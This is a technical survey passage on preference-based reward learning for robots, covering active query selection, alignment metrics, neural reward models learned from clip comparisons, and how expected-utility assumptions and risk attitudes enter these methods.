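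For a car with two controls and five time steps, the two control sequences alone contain 20 numbers. The program replaces the expectations with averages over its sample of weights and repeatedly improves the numbers with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slope of the objective and an estimate of its curvature. Every candidate pair obeys the dynamics, because the program generates it by feeding controls through f. But the objective has many peaks, and Palan and colleagues note that the search is only guaranteed to find a local maximum. Sometimes the program can learn little about what the person wants from either of the resulting trajectories.

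The search is also slow. When Bıyık and Sadigh timed it, the program took an average of 79 seconds to produce one driving question and 189 seconds to produce one about a simulated swimming robot. Someone answering 20 driving questions would therefore spend about 26 minutes waiting for them. To reduce the wait, Bıyık and Sadigh generated questions in batches.

### What the convergence bound promises

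The method is *greedy*, meaning that it picks the best next question without considering the ones after it. Ideally, it would plan the whole series of questions in advance, allowing for every possible answer, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how much the greedy method loses. If the best adaptive strategy removes a certain volume in k questions, the greedy method removes at least 1 − ε of that volume in k ln(1/ε) questions. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, it needs at most three times as many questions to remove 95% of the volume, and at most 4.6 times as many to remove 99%. The proof relies on volume removal being *submodular*, a form of diminishing returns in which a question removes less volume the more questions come before it.

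Bıyık and Sadigh state the conditions for the bound when they extend it to batches. The proof assumes that people answer according to the logistic formula, and it ignores errors from approximating that formula, representing the belief by a sample and searching for the best question. Ignoring the search error is hard to accept, because the search finds only local maxima.

Even when all its conditions are met, the bound concerns volume, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that under the logistic formula, a pair of identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the volume but leaves the relative belief in the candidates unchanged. A program with a perfect search could ask such questions for ever and still satisfy the bound.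 Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the method works in practice because the search gets stuck on other, more useful questions, and they propose choosing questions by information gain instead.

### Measuring success with alignment

To test the method in simulation, researchers pick some true weights, let a program answer questions according to them, and check how close the learned weights come. The 2017 measure, *alignment*, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

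$$m = \frac{w_{\text{true}}\cdot\hat{w}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}$$

Here ŵ is the average of the weights under the belief. An alignment of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the person in the worked example has true weights of (0.1, 0.9), the alignment is 0.78 at the start, when the average is (0.5, 0.5), and 0.94 after one answer, when the average is (0.32, 0.68).

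*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* calculates alignment differently, by taking the cosine for each vector in the sample and averaging the results. On the same example this gives 0.67 before the answer and 0.84 after it, so alignment figures from different papers are not always comparable.

A high alignment doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The delivery robot's weights of 7, 1 and −110 have an alignment of 0.9995 with weights of 7, 1 and −210. Yet at a 2% risk of collision, a robot that maximises expected reward goes through the square with the first set and takes the empty street with the second. The alignment is high because the collision weight is much larger than the others and dominates the angle. Measuring delay in hours instead of minutes would change the alignment without changing anything about the customer.

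Wilde and colleagues tested how well alignment predicts behaviour. They generated 40 simulated users for the driving task and 200 estimates of each user's weights. For each estimate they calculated an alignment error and a *path error*, which is how much worse the robot's chosen path is than the best one, judged by the user's true weights. They then moved the other car to create five new situations and measured the path error there. The path error in the new situations correlated strongly with the original path error (0.92) but only weakly with the alignment error (0.28). With more features the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. In a third task, where a robot crossed a building with areas that the user had marked as good or bad, neither measure predicted the path error in new situations. Each weight in that task applied to one place, so a trip through one part of the building gave little information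 about the rest.

Measuring alignment also requires the true weights, which nobody knows for a real person. Researchers can ask participants to answer as if they had a given set of weights, or check the learned reward against answers the program hasn't seen. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) does the latter, with ten held-out questions.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that shares a road with other vehicles. They compared it with learning from questions that the program did not choose actively, and with active learning that did not synthesise its own trajectories. Their method approached the true reward faster than either. The answers in these simulations came from a reward function of the kind the method assumes, so the result supports the way the method picks questions but does not show whether people have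 such a reward function.

Later tests show that the advantage depends on the task. Bıyık and Sadigh compared the 2017 method with their batch methods in several simulated environments. The 2017 method needed the fewest questions in a simple linear system, where the search is easy. It did poorly at landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, and they suspect the search was getting stuck on bad questions.

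Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study, in which the reward functions learned for different participants were similar. Katz and colleagues report that Sadigh's team suggested a more expressive set of features may be necessary to tell individual drivers apart. At least two other explanations are possible. People may agree about what good driving is, or the method may be bad at detecting differences.

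The 2018 study by Bıyık and Sadigh makes the last explanation less likely. Ten people answered 150 questions on driving and 150 on tossing, which the program chose in batches by volume removal. Their driving weights were again very similar, with two exceptions. One person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, however, the same ten people fell into four groups, depending on which basket they preferred and how they viewed a miss, so the method can find differences when the features can express them. The instructions may also have mattered. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), participants could choose either basket, but the experimenters told them to aim for safe and efficient driving.

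Katz and colleagues tested the original four features. Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 questions each, and the researchers trained a small neural network to add one extra feature for each driver. They then tried to predict the answers to 75 new questions. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The learned features also differed from driver to driver, which suggests that the original four weren't just missing something all drivers care about. At least some of the similarity found in 2017 probably came from describing driving with too few features.

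### Planning with the learned weights

Once the questions are over, the program averages the belief to get ŵ and looks for the controls that give the highest reward from the robot's current state:

$$\max_{u}\; \hat{w}\cdot\varphi\bigl(\xi(x^0, u, v)\bigr)$$

Finding the best trajectory for a given set of weights is the same kind of search as before, with one trajectory instead of two, and it can also get stuck. Katz and colleagues start from ten random points and keep the best result. In the 2018 driving study, the car's speed was fixed and the planner chose only the steering. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in that scenario.

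As in Ramachandran and Amir's method, planning with the average weights gives the highest average score over the whole belief, so the robot is risk-neutral about its uncertainty over the person's weights. After the single answer in the worked example, ŵ is (0.32, 0.68), and trajectory B, with features (0, 2), scores 1.35. Suppose a compromise trajectory with features (1.2, 1.2) is also available, which scores 1.2 whichever candidate is right. The robot picks B, although there is an 11% chance that the person is the speed-lover, for whom B is worth only 0.2. A more cautious robot would choose the compromise or ask another question.

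The whole procedure, from the first question to the final plan, depends on these assumptions:

- The designer knows the dynamics, which involve no chance, and the robot can observe the full state.
- Other agents behave the same way whatever the robot does.
- The features include everything the person cares about.
- The value of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features.
- The person's weights stay the same throughout the session and from one situation to another.
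- Before the first answer, all weights in the unit ball are equally likely.
- The probability of an answer depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories, through the logistic formula, with the same noise on every question.
- Mistakes on different questions are independent.
- The approximate likelihood, the finite sample and the local search are all accurate enough.
- The robot should act on the average of its belief about the weights.

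The list does not include the assumption that people maximise expected utility over uncertain outcomes, because every trajectory in the 2017 model has a known outcome. Biyik and colleagues say that they kept the dynamics deterministic to allow comparison with the earlier work, and that their method extends easily to systems with chance if the program picks its questions from a prepared set of trajectories. That extension solves the problem of generating questions, but a robot that plans under uncertainty with the learned weights also needs a rule for valuing gambles, and the person only compared trajectories with known outcomes.

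## Neural-network rewards learned from short clips, 2017 to 2026

The linear method requires someone to write the features before the first question can be put to a person. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed this step in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by using a neural network as the reward function. The network maps what the robot observes and does at one moment to a reward for that moment. They used it to train Atari players and simulated robots, some with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).

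A neural network can represent far more reward functions than a formula with a handful of weights can, so learning a good one usually takes more human answers. To make each answer quick, the researchers showed people *segments*, clips one or two seconds long, instead of whole runs. Answers took three to five seconds on average.

### How the network learns from an answer

Write r̂(o, a) for the reward that the network predicts for observation o and action a. The sum of these predictions over a segment σ is its *partial return*. The model of the person's choice is

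$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

which is the logistic choice model again, with partial return as the value and β = 1. Training adjusts the network to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the answer that the person chose:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Bigl[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Bigr]$$

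Here μ records the person's answer. It is (1, 0) if they picked segment 1, (0, 1) if they picked segment 2 and (½, ½) if they called the two equally good. If they said they couldn't compare the segments, the program ignored the pair.

Suppose the network predicts a partial return of 3 for one clip of the delivery robot and 2 for another. The model then gives the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if they choose the other clip, the loss is 1.31. Because the partial return is a plain sum, training on the answer pushes the predicted reward up equally at every moment of the chosen clip and down equally at every moment of the rejected one. A single answer therefore can't show which moment mattered, but over many answers, the kinds of moment that often appear in chosen clips end up with high rewards.

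Christiano and colleagues note that summing rewards over a clip also assumes people are indifferent to when something happens within it. Later researchers have disputed whether people judge clips by summed reward.

The plain formula handles careless mistakes badly. If two partial returns differ by 10, an answer in favour of the worse clip adds 10 to the loss, and the network may distort its other predictions to fit that answer. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This gives the worse clip at least a 5% chance of being chosen, so no answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

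### Asking questions during training

While people answer questions, a reinforcement learning algorithm tries out behaviour and adjusts the robot's policy to collect more predicted reward. The program takes new pairs of clips from this behaviour and keeps retraining the reward network on all the answers so far.

When the program requested all its comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the network learned only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

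To choose which pairs of clips people will compare, the program trains an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on a different random resample of people's earlier answers. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks disagree most.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks. For six of them, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared 700 pairs of clips. One of the researchers made the comparisons for the other two tasks because time was short. In separate runs, a script made 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons, always picking the clip with the higher true reward.

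With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained directly on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than those robots, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human answers were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as scripted ones. They worked better than scripted answers for training a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where it stood upright. However, each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

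These tests show that people can pass on a goal that somebody else has already written down. The researchers also taught behaviour for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers answered themselves in under an hour.

### How the neural method differs from the linear one

The network can represent preferences that a weighted sum of fixed features can't. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) gives a simulated example with nonlinear true preferences. A linear reward model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, but a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also measures its own uncertainty, kept improving.

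The linear method usually needs fewer answers, such as about 70 in Bıyık and Sadigh's driving study or six per task in *CRED*, so researchers still use features when people have little time, as in *Asking Smarter Questions*. But the difference in effort is smaller than the difference in the number of answers. At three to five seconds each, 700 answers take 35 minutes to an hour.

Three networks measure uncertainty about the reward much more roughly than the linear method's probability distribution does, since all three can make the same wrong prediction. Christiano and colleagues call their way of choosing questions a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

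The linear method designs both runs for the same situation, but the neural method can only pick clips from what the robot has already done, so one clip might show an empty street and the other a crowded square. The person then has to separate how well the robot behaved from how easy its situation was. In both methods the program chooses the questions, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves people no way to direct what the robot learns.

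Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model of the dynamics, so the robot can train in a world where outcomes depend partly on chance. The algorithm maximises average predicted reward, although again no comparisons between gambles support the averaging.

### Getting more from each answer and each run

The predicted reward changes whenever the network learns from new answers. Christiano's team therefore used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, which takes a great deal of practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reuses old experience. Each time the reward network changes, the program recalculates the predicted rewards for everything the robot has done. This *relabelling* lets the robot keep learning from its earliest attempts, using the latest estimate of what the person wants.

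An untrained robot mostly twitches, so comparing two clips of it provides little information. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore by itself before anyone compares clips, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. By the time a person sees any clips, the robot is doing a variety of things.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted answers matched the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method, with up to 2,100 answers, did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to the older method improved it on two of the three tasks, so part of PEBBLE's advantage came from better clips. Asking about uncertain pairs helped on the hardest task, a four-legged walk, but made no difference on the two easier ones.

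The researchers then made the comparisons themselves. Teaching a backflip took 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, although in both cases success was judged by watching the result. A two-legged robot could get the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while walking on one leg, but after 200 comparisons from the researchers it walked on both legs.

Scripted teachers remain common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses scripted users with different tastes and adds several kinds of simulated error to their answers. It still describes the 2017 network as the standard architecture.

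A physical robot may also break something while it practises. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) had the robot learn a model that predicts the results of its actions. The robot can then use this model to plan and to show people simulated runs that it has never carried out. The program chooses which pairs of runs people compare by information gain, which it estimates with an ensemble of reward networks.

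In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons, the robot from Liu's team succeeded on every test after 30 practice runs. PEBBLE succeeded on 81% of tests after 100 runs and on all of them after 200. However, Liu's team had first used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, while PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. For one user, Liu's method therefore takes 1,030 runs in total and PEBBLE takes 350. Liu's method saves runs only when there are more users, because the dynamics stay the same whoever gives the answers. If PEBBLE can reuse its exploration as well, the two methods need the same number of runs at five users. A scripted teacher gave all the answers, making no mistakes and skipping any pair that was too close to call.

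### Reasons and personal tastes

People usually know why they prefer one clip, but the 2017 method records only which one they chose. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets them add a reason in their own words. The language model GPT-4 identifies which features the reason mentions, whether the person approved of them, and whether each was high or low. If someone writes that the robot kept well away from people, the program finds the part of the preferred clip where the distance was greatest and trains the network to give that part a higher reward.

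In two simulated tasks, PREDILECT did better with 200 answers than PEBBLE's predecessor did with 400. The answers came from a script that chose wrongly 10% of the time and also gave reasons for its choices. The test favoured PREDILECT, because the reasons in one task concerned the robot's forward speed, which accounts for most of that task's reward.

The researchers also recruited people online, and 20 in each of two groups passed an attention check. Everyone compared 20 pairs of clips of a simulated robot moving past three people to a goal. The robot trained by the group that could give reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, against about 0.6 for the other group's robot. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader about the features 86% of the time, but nobody had mentioned about 12% of the features it reported. The method also requires a designer to list the features that GPT-4 should look for,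 a task that the neural network had made unnecessary.

Each of those groups trained a single robot together. An assistive arm that feeds someone should suit that person, but having every user teach it to find a mouth would waste effort. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start with an arm that can already do the task. They leave its policy unchanged and train a second network to adjust its actions to the user's preferences.

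In simulation, a scripted teacher gave 5,000 answers for each task and type of user. For a "neutral" user, the original arm fed the user successfully 92% of the time and the adjusted one 88%. Retraining the arm's policy on the learned reward lowered the success rate to 73%. An earlier method that learned from scratch reached 41%, but its developers had used 50,000 answers.

Eight people then gave 200 answers each, ten after watching a real arm make pairs of feeding attempts and 190 after watching videos. They rated the adjusted arm as more satisfying and more personal than either the original or the retrained one.

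The simulated users also included a "cautious" one, who put more weight on gentle force and avoiding spills. Like the delivery customer's dislike of collisions, this is different from disliking risk.

### A belief over learned features

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replace the ensemble with a single network and a probability distribution over the weights in its last layer. They train the network as usual, then measure how steeply the loss rises as those weights move away from their best values. The steeper the rise, the more precisely the answers determine the weights. The *Laplace approximation* then gives a normal distribution centred on the best values, with the inverse of the loss's curvature as its covariance.

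The last layer computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs. The program therefore has a probability distribution over reward weights, as in the linear method, but the weights apply to features it has learned.

The new method has been tested on a mathematical function and a small language model, but not on robots. In the language model test, another reward model stood in for the human judge. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version predicted 59.7% of new answers correctly, against 56.1% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Ordinary training used randomly chosen pairs, so the result doesn't show that the new method beats an ensemble.

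### Reward models for many robots

All these methods learn a new reward for each task. In 2026 researchers trained general models that use a video of any robot to rate how well it is carrying out a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers tested the model on a benchmark with labels that people had checked.

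Failed attempts are hard to score because progress can go up and down. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons, generated automatically from over a million recorded runs by 21 types of robot, without asking people any new questions. It ranks a successful run above a failed one, a run of the right task above a run of the wrong one, and a video played forwards above one that goes into reverse.

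The same network learns to predict progress at each moment and to pick the better of two videos. On scenes absent from the training data, training on progress alone gave a rank correlation of 0.31 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful runs. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. When the researchers used the model to train a real robot arm, the arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when they used RoboReward.

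Robometer uses one part of its network to pick the better video directly and another to supply the reward. The choice therefore doesn't have to follow from a difference between two sums of rewards, as it does in the partial-return model.

Scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, asked the language model GPT-5-mini for both and found that the two disagreed about the order of 20% of pairs. They trust the comparisons and change the scores as little as possible to match them. Suppose four videos, from worst to best according to the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so both videos get the average, 2.5, rounded up to 3.

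People labelled the 7,030 test items. The resulting model matched their labels on 81% of comparisons, about the same as GPT-5-mini, while a RoboReward model of the same size matched them on 63%. On a smaller sample, the resulting model's comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, and its scores had a correlation of 0.42.

These general models mostly measure whether a robot has done its task, which is only part of what a person may care about. The delivery robot completes its task whether it takes the empty street or crosses the crowded square without touching anyone, so a model that scores progress may rate the two runs the same.

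## Where expected utility enters, and what it made computable

The delivery customer compares two recordings and knows how each run ended, but the robot must choose between routes without knowing how either will end. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap for robots that move among pedestrians, where the usual preference queries often show deterministic trajectories but real navigation produces a range of outcomes. Someone who hates gambling and someone who enjoys it can give the same answers to every such deterministic query, because none of the queries contains a gamble.

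### Where the averaging happens

In most methods, the planner averages over outcomes. Christiano and colleagues fit their reward network to comparisons of finished clips, and the averaging happens only when a reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the network. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* also defines a policy's value as its expected total reward, but the expert compares only short finished runs.

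The model of the person's answers needs an average too if the question itself involves chance. Suppose the robot asks the customer to choose between the two routes, not between two recordings. The program then has to put a value on a lottery. The usual formula, which Tung and colleagues use for their standard learner, is

$$V(A) = \sum_k p_k\, w\cdot\varphi(\xi_k)$$

where action A leads to trajectory ξₖ with probability pₖ. The logistic choice model then works with V(A) − V(B). Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, study robots that predict what a human partner will do, and they write the same average into their definition of a noisily rational person.

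Some questions are harder to classify. In Akrour and colleagues' method, the expert sees a run of each policy, and Wilson and colleagues object that the expert would need to know how well the policies perform on average. In their own method, the expert judges only the short runs shown on screen, but their model of the answers still contains an expectation. They assume that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the run closer to what that policy would do. Since the ideal policy can produce different runs, the model averages the distance over all of them. This average is unrelated to the expert's attitude to accidents because it covers only the chance in the expert's ideal policy.

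### Averaging and linear utility are separate assumptions

The formula for V(A) weights each outcome by its true probability, and it also takes the utility of an outcome to be its reward, w · φ. Either assumption can fail without the other. The cautious customer from the two-route example weights outcomes by their true probabilities but has a curved utility, which puts the collision at −200 instead of −100. Another customer might accept the reward as it stands but treat a 2% chance as if it were 10%. The slow route is worth 7 to all of these people, and the fast route is worth:

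| Customer | Weight on the collision | Utility of the collision | Value of the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 2% | −100 | 7.8 |
| Curved utility | 2% | −200 | 5.8 |
| Distorted probability | 10% | −100 | −1 |
| Both | 10% | −200 | −11 |

Only the risk-neutral customer wants the robot to cut through the square. But the customer with the curved utility also maximises expected utility, so caution by itself is not evidence against expected utility. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* gives the example of a quiz-show contestant deciding whether to try for a million dollars. In a single decision with such high stakes, it is rational to maximise the expectation of a curved utility, and contestants typically turn down gambles with a better average payoff.

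Designers can loosen the linear assumption by adding features. If utility is a quadratic function of the total reward R, it contains the term

$$R^2 = (w\cdot\varphi)^2 = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\varphi_i\varphi_j$$

which is itself a weighted sum, with products of features in place of the features. Someone who adds every product to the list can therefore represent a quadratic utility with a linear formula. For the four driving features this means ten extra products, and 14 weights to learn instead of four.

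*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which allows the reward to be nonlinear in the features. A planner can still average that reward over outcomes, so a nonlinear reward is compatible with expected utility.

### One vector in place of a lottery

With both assumptions in place, the weights come out of the sum:

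$$V(A) = \sum_k p_k\, w\cdot\varphi(\xi_k) = w\cdot\sum_k p_k\,\varphi(\xi_k) = w\cdot\mu(A)$$

Abbeel and Ng used this identity for policies. The program needs only the lottery's average features, μ(A). A question about two lotteries therefore works like a question about two recordings, with ψ = μ(A) − μ(B), and the belief update and the rule for choosing questions stay the same.

Tung and colleagues simulate each robot action 50 times and describe each outcome with five features, which makes 250 numbers. Averaging each feature over the 50 outcomes reduces these to five. To score the action under 1,000 candidate weight vectors, a program then computes 1,000 weighted sums instead of 50,000. With a curved utility, it would need all 50 outcomes for every candidate, because the curve applies after the weights.

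The averaging also discards information that some people care about. LaValle (2020), in *Comparing rewards*, a section of his textbook on planning, offers the reader three options:

- €1,000 for certain
- a coin toss for €2,000 or nothing
- a two-thirds chance of winning €3,000 and a one-third chance of losing €3,000

All three options average €1,000. If money is the only feature, they have the same μ, and the model predicts that people will split evenly between any two of them, whatever the weights. Even if a person refused the third option a hundred times, the program's estimate of the weights would not change.

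### A belief with one peak

The logarithm of the probability of an answer I is −ln(1 + e^{−I w·ψ}). Its second derivative along any direction d in the space of weights is

$$-p\,(1-p)\,(d\cdot\psi)^2$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. This is never positive, and adding up many answers keeps it that way. The log-likelihood is therefore *concave*, which is why the standard method's belief has only one peak.

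This property can fail when the utility is curved. Suppose a customer chooses between a robot that arrives exactly on time and one that is equally likely to arrive a minute early or a minute late. The reward R is the number of minutes early multiplied by an unknown weight w, and the customer has the risk-averse utility 1 − e^{−R}. The punctual robot has a utility of 0, and the unpredictable one has an expected utility of 1 − (e^w + e^{−w})/2. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the punctual robot is 50% if w = 0, 63% if w is 1 or −1, and 94% if w is 2 or −2.

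If the customer picks the punctual robot, the program learns that they probably care about timing, but not whether they prefer early or late deliveries. Its belief, which started out uniform between −2 and 2, now has a peak at each end. The standard method would plan with the average of that belief, which is 0, the least likely value.

Concavity requires the value to be linear in w, but doesn't require people to use true probabilities. If researchers knew that everyone treated 2% as 10%, they could put 10% into the formula and keep the single peak. This substitution doesn't work for cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a descriptive model of choice under risk with a reference point, heavier weight on losses and distorted probabilities. In CPT, the weight on an outcome depends on whether it is a gain or a loss and on how it ranks among the others, and both depend on the unknown w.

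Reward networks don't have this advantage even under risk neutrality, because their predictions are not linear in the network's parameters. Concavity is therefore a much weaker reason for averaging in the methods that followed Christiano's than in methods with hand-written features.

### Fewer numbers to learn

Kwon et al. and Tung et al. both describe a person's attitude to risk with five parameters from cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Two control how gains and losses curve, one sets the extra weight on losses, and two distort probabilities. The robot in Tung et al. has five reward weights, so these parameters double the number of unknowns.

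Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a program needs at least 15 answers to place each of five numbers in one of eight equally likely ranges, and at least 30 to do the same for ten numbers. People's mistakes increase both numbers of answers. Recordings with known outcomes provide no information about how people distort probabilities, so some of the extra questions would have to involve gambles.

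Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit the additional parameters. Tung and colleagues found a similar drawback in simulation. When the teacher maximised expected utility, a learner that assumed this had lower regret than one that also fitted CPT parameters.

A program that models attitudes to risk also needs the probabilities the person had in mind. Kwon and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that the robot needs the rewards and probabilities behind each human choice. A customer comparing recordings doesn't need to know how often trips through the square go wrong, and the robot can supply that figure when it plans.

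A reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't need to compute a policy's average total reward. The total from one run is an unbiased estimate of that average, so the algorithm can learn from each run as it comes. It can average a curved utility of the total over runs in the same way. Distorted probabilities are harder to handle because a single run isn't enough to determine how likely its outcome was, such as whether it was a 2% accident or a 98% routine trip. The program has to estimate the whole distribution before it can weight the outcome.

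### Planning one step at a time

Planning depends on averaging more than learning does. For a sum of rewards, the expectation of the whole is the sum of the expectations, so the reward that the robot has already earned adds the same amount to every option and drops out of the choice. The best achievable value from state s then satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

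A planner can start at the last step and work backwards, storing one number for each state. With ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, but for a robot with 1,000 states, working backwards takes only 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 evaluations.

A curved utility breaks the equation within two steps. Suppose a robot makes two trips, and the first earns 0 or 16 points with equal probability. For the second trip, it can take a safe route worth 6 points, or a risky one that earns 16 or 0 with equal probability. A risk-neutral planner always takes the risky route, which is worth 8 on average. Now suppose the customer's utility is the square root of the total:

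| Points from the first trip | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √6 = 2.45 | (√16 + √0)/2 = 2.00 |
| 16 | √22 = 4.69 | (√32 + √16)/2 = 4.83 |

This customer wants the safe route after a bad first trip and the risky one after a good first trip. The robot is in the same place with the same options both times, so a planner that stores one number per state assigns both cases the same value. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem, but if the total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, the planner needs 101 copies of every state.

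Exponential utility is a partial exception. Since e^{−(x+y)} = e^{−x}e^{−y}, past reward multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor and doesn't affect which is best. But discounting shrinks later rewards, which makes later gambles less risky, so the best policy may take more risks over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out that an optimal policy for this utility need not be stationary, meaning it need not use the same rule at every step.

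Other risk-averse objectives pose a similar problem. In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) consider objectives such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Such an objective is easy to interpret when applied to the total reward, but the best action can then depend on the whole history. The planner can keep a version of the Bellman equation by applying the objective afresh at every step, but the result is hard to interpret.

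### The reasons researchers gave

Most of these advantages are a reconstruction, since the early papers on learning from comparisons say little about why a robot should average. Christiano and colleagues discuss discounting but not risk when they set out their method. The benefit they mention is that a program with a reward can use any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the task. Wilson and colleagues define a policy's value in one sentence without further discussion, and Akrour and colleagues are similarly brief in calling the average score the natural definition.

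Sadigh and colleagues had less to justify, as did Bıyık and Sadigh, because their models were deterministic and so neither the questions nor the plans involved lotteries. Bıyık and Sadigh introduce the logistic formula simply as a common model of noisy answers.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the noisily rational model's popularity to its simplicity, and add that the model makes sense when rewards are certain. But they were describing other people's work in order to propose an alternative. Likewise, the warnings about extra parameters come from researchers who were adding such parameters themselves. So there is little sign that the founders compared averaging with other rules and chose it. They more likely took it from reinforcement learning, where it was already standard.

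### The argument from the long run

LaValle illustrates the long-run defence of averaging with a game-show contestant who can take $10,000 or toss a coin for $25,000 or nothing. Many people would take the money. He then lets the contestant play 100 times, choosing each time between $100 and a coin toss for $250. Someone who always tosses the coin now ends up with more than $10,000 about 97% of the time, so refusing to gamble looks like a mistake.

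Rare accidents, such as the delivery robot's collisions, take much longer to even out than coin tosses. Over 100 trips, the slow route earns 700 points and the square earns 780 on average. The square earns more only if there are two collisions or fewer, which has a probability of 68%. It takes about 1,000 trips for the square's chance of earning more to reach 95%. Even then, punctual deliveries to other people don't make up for the injuries to pedestrians.

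The argument also assumes that the series continues after a bad outcome. Suppose the company loses its permit after a collision, with 1,000 trips still to come at 7 points each. A 2% chance of losing 7,000 points is an average loss of 140 points, far more than the 3 points gained by arriving early, so a risk-neutral planner would avoid the square. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that a planner with a standard risk-neutral objective can behave much as prospect theory describes if some failures are permanent. Apparent risk aversion may therefore be concern about consequences that the designer left out of the model.

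### What the axioms support

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides a defence of maximising expected utility that doesn't rely on repetition. People who violate its axioms can do badly by their own standards. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility* gives the example of a *money pump*, in which someone whose preferences run in a circle swaps one outcome for a second, swaps that for a third, and then pays to get back to the first. They can keep doing this until they run out of money.

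The theorem starts from preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In LaValle's procedure, the designer likewise begins by asking the client to choose between lotteries and checking that the choices are consistent. If they are, the designer can use the resulting utility function as the reward, as *Constructing a utility function* explains. Robots that learn from recordings instead fit a reward to choices between known outcomes, then average it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this average will match the person's preferences between lotteries. LaValle also reports a practical objection to starting with lotteries, that nobody can realistically state preferences over all of them.

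Even a utility function obtained in the proper order applies to whole trajectories, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold.

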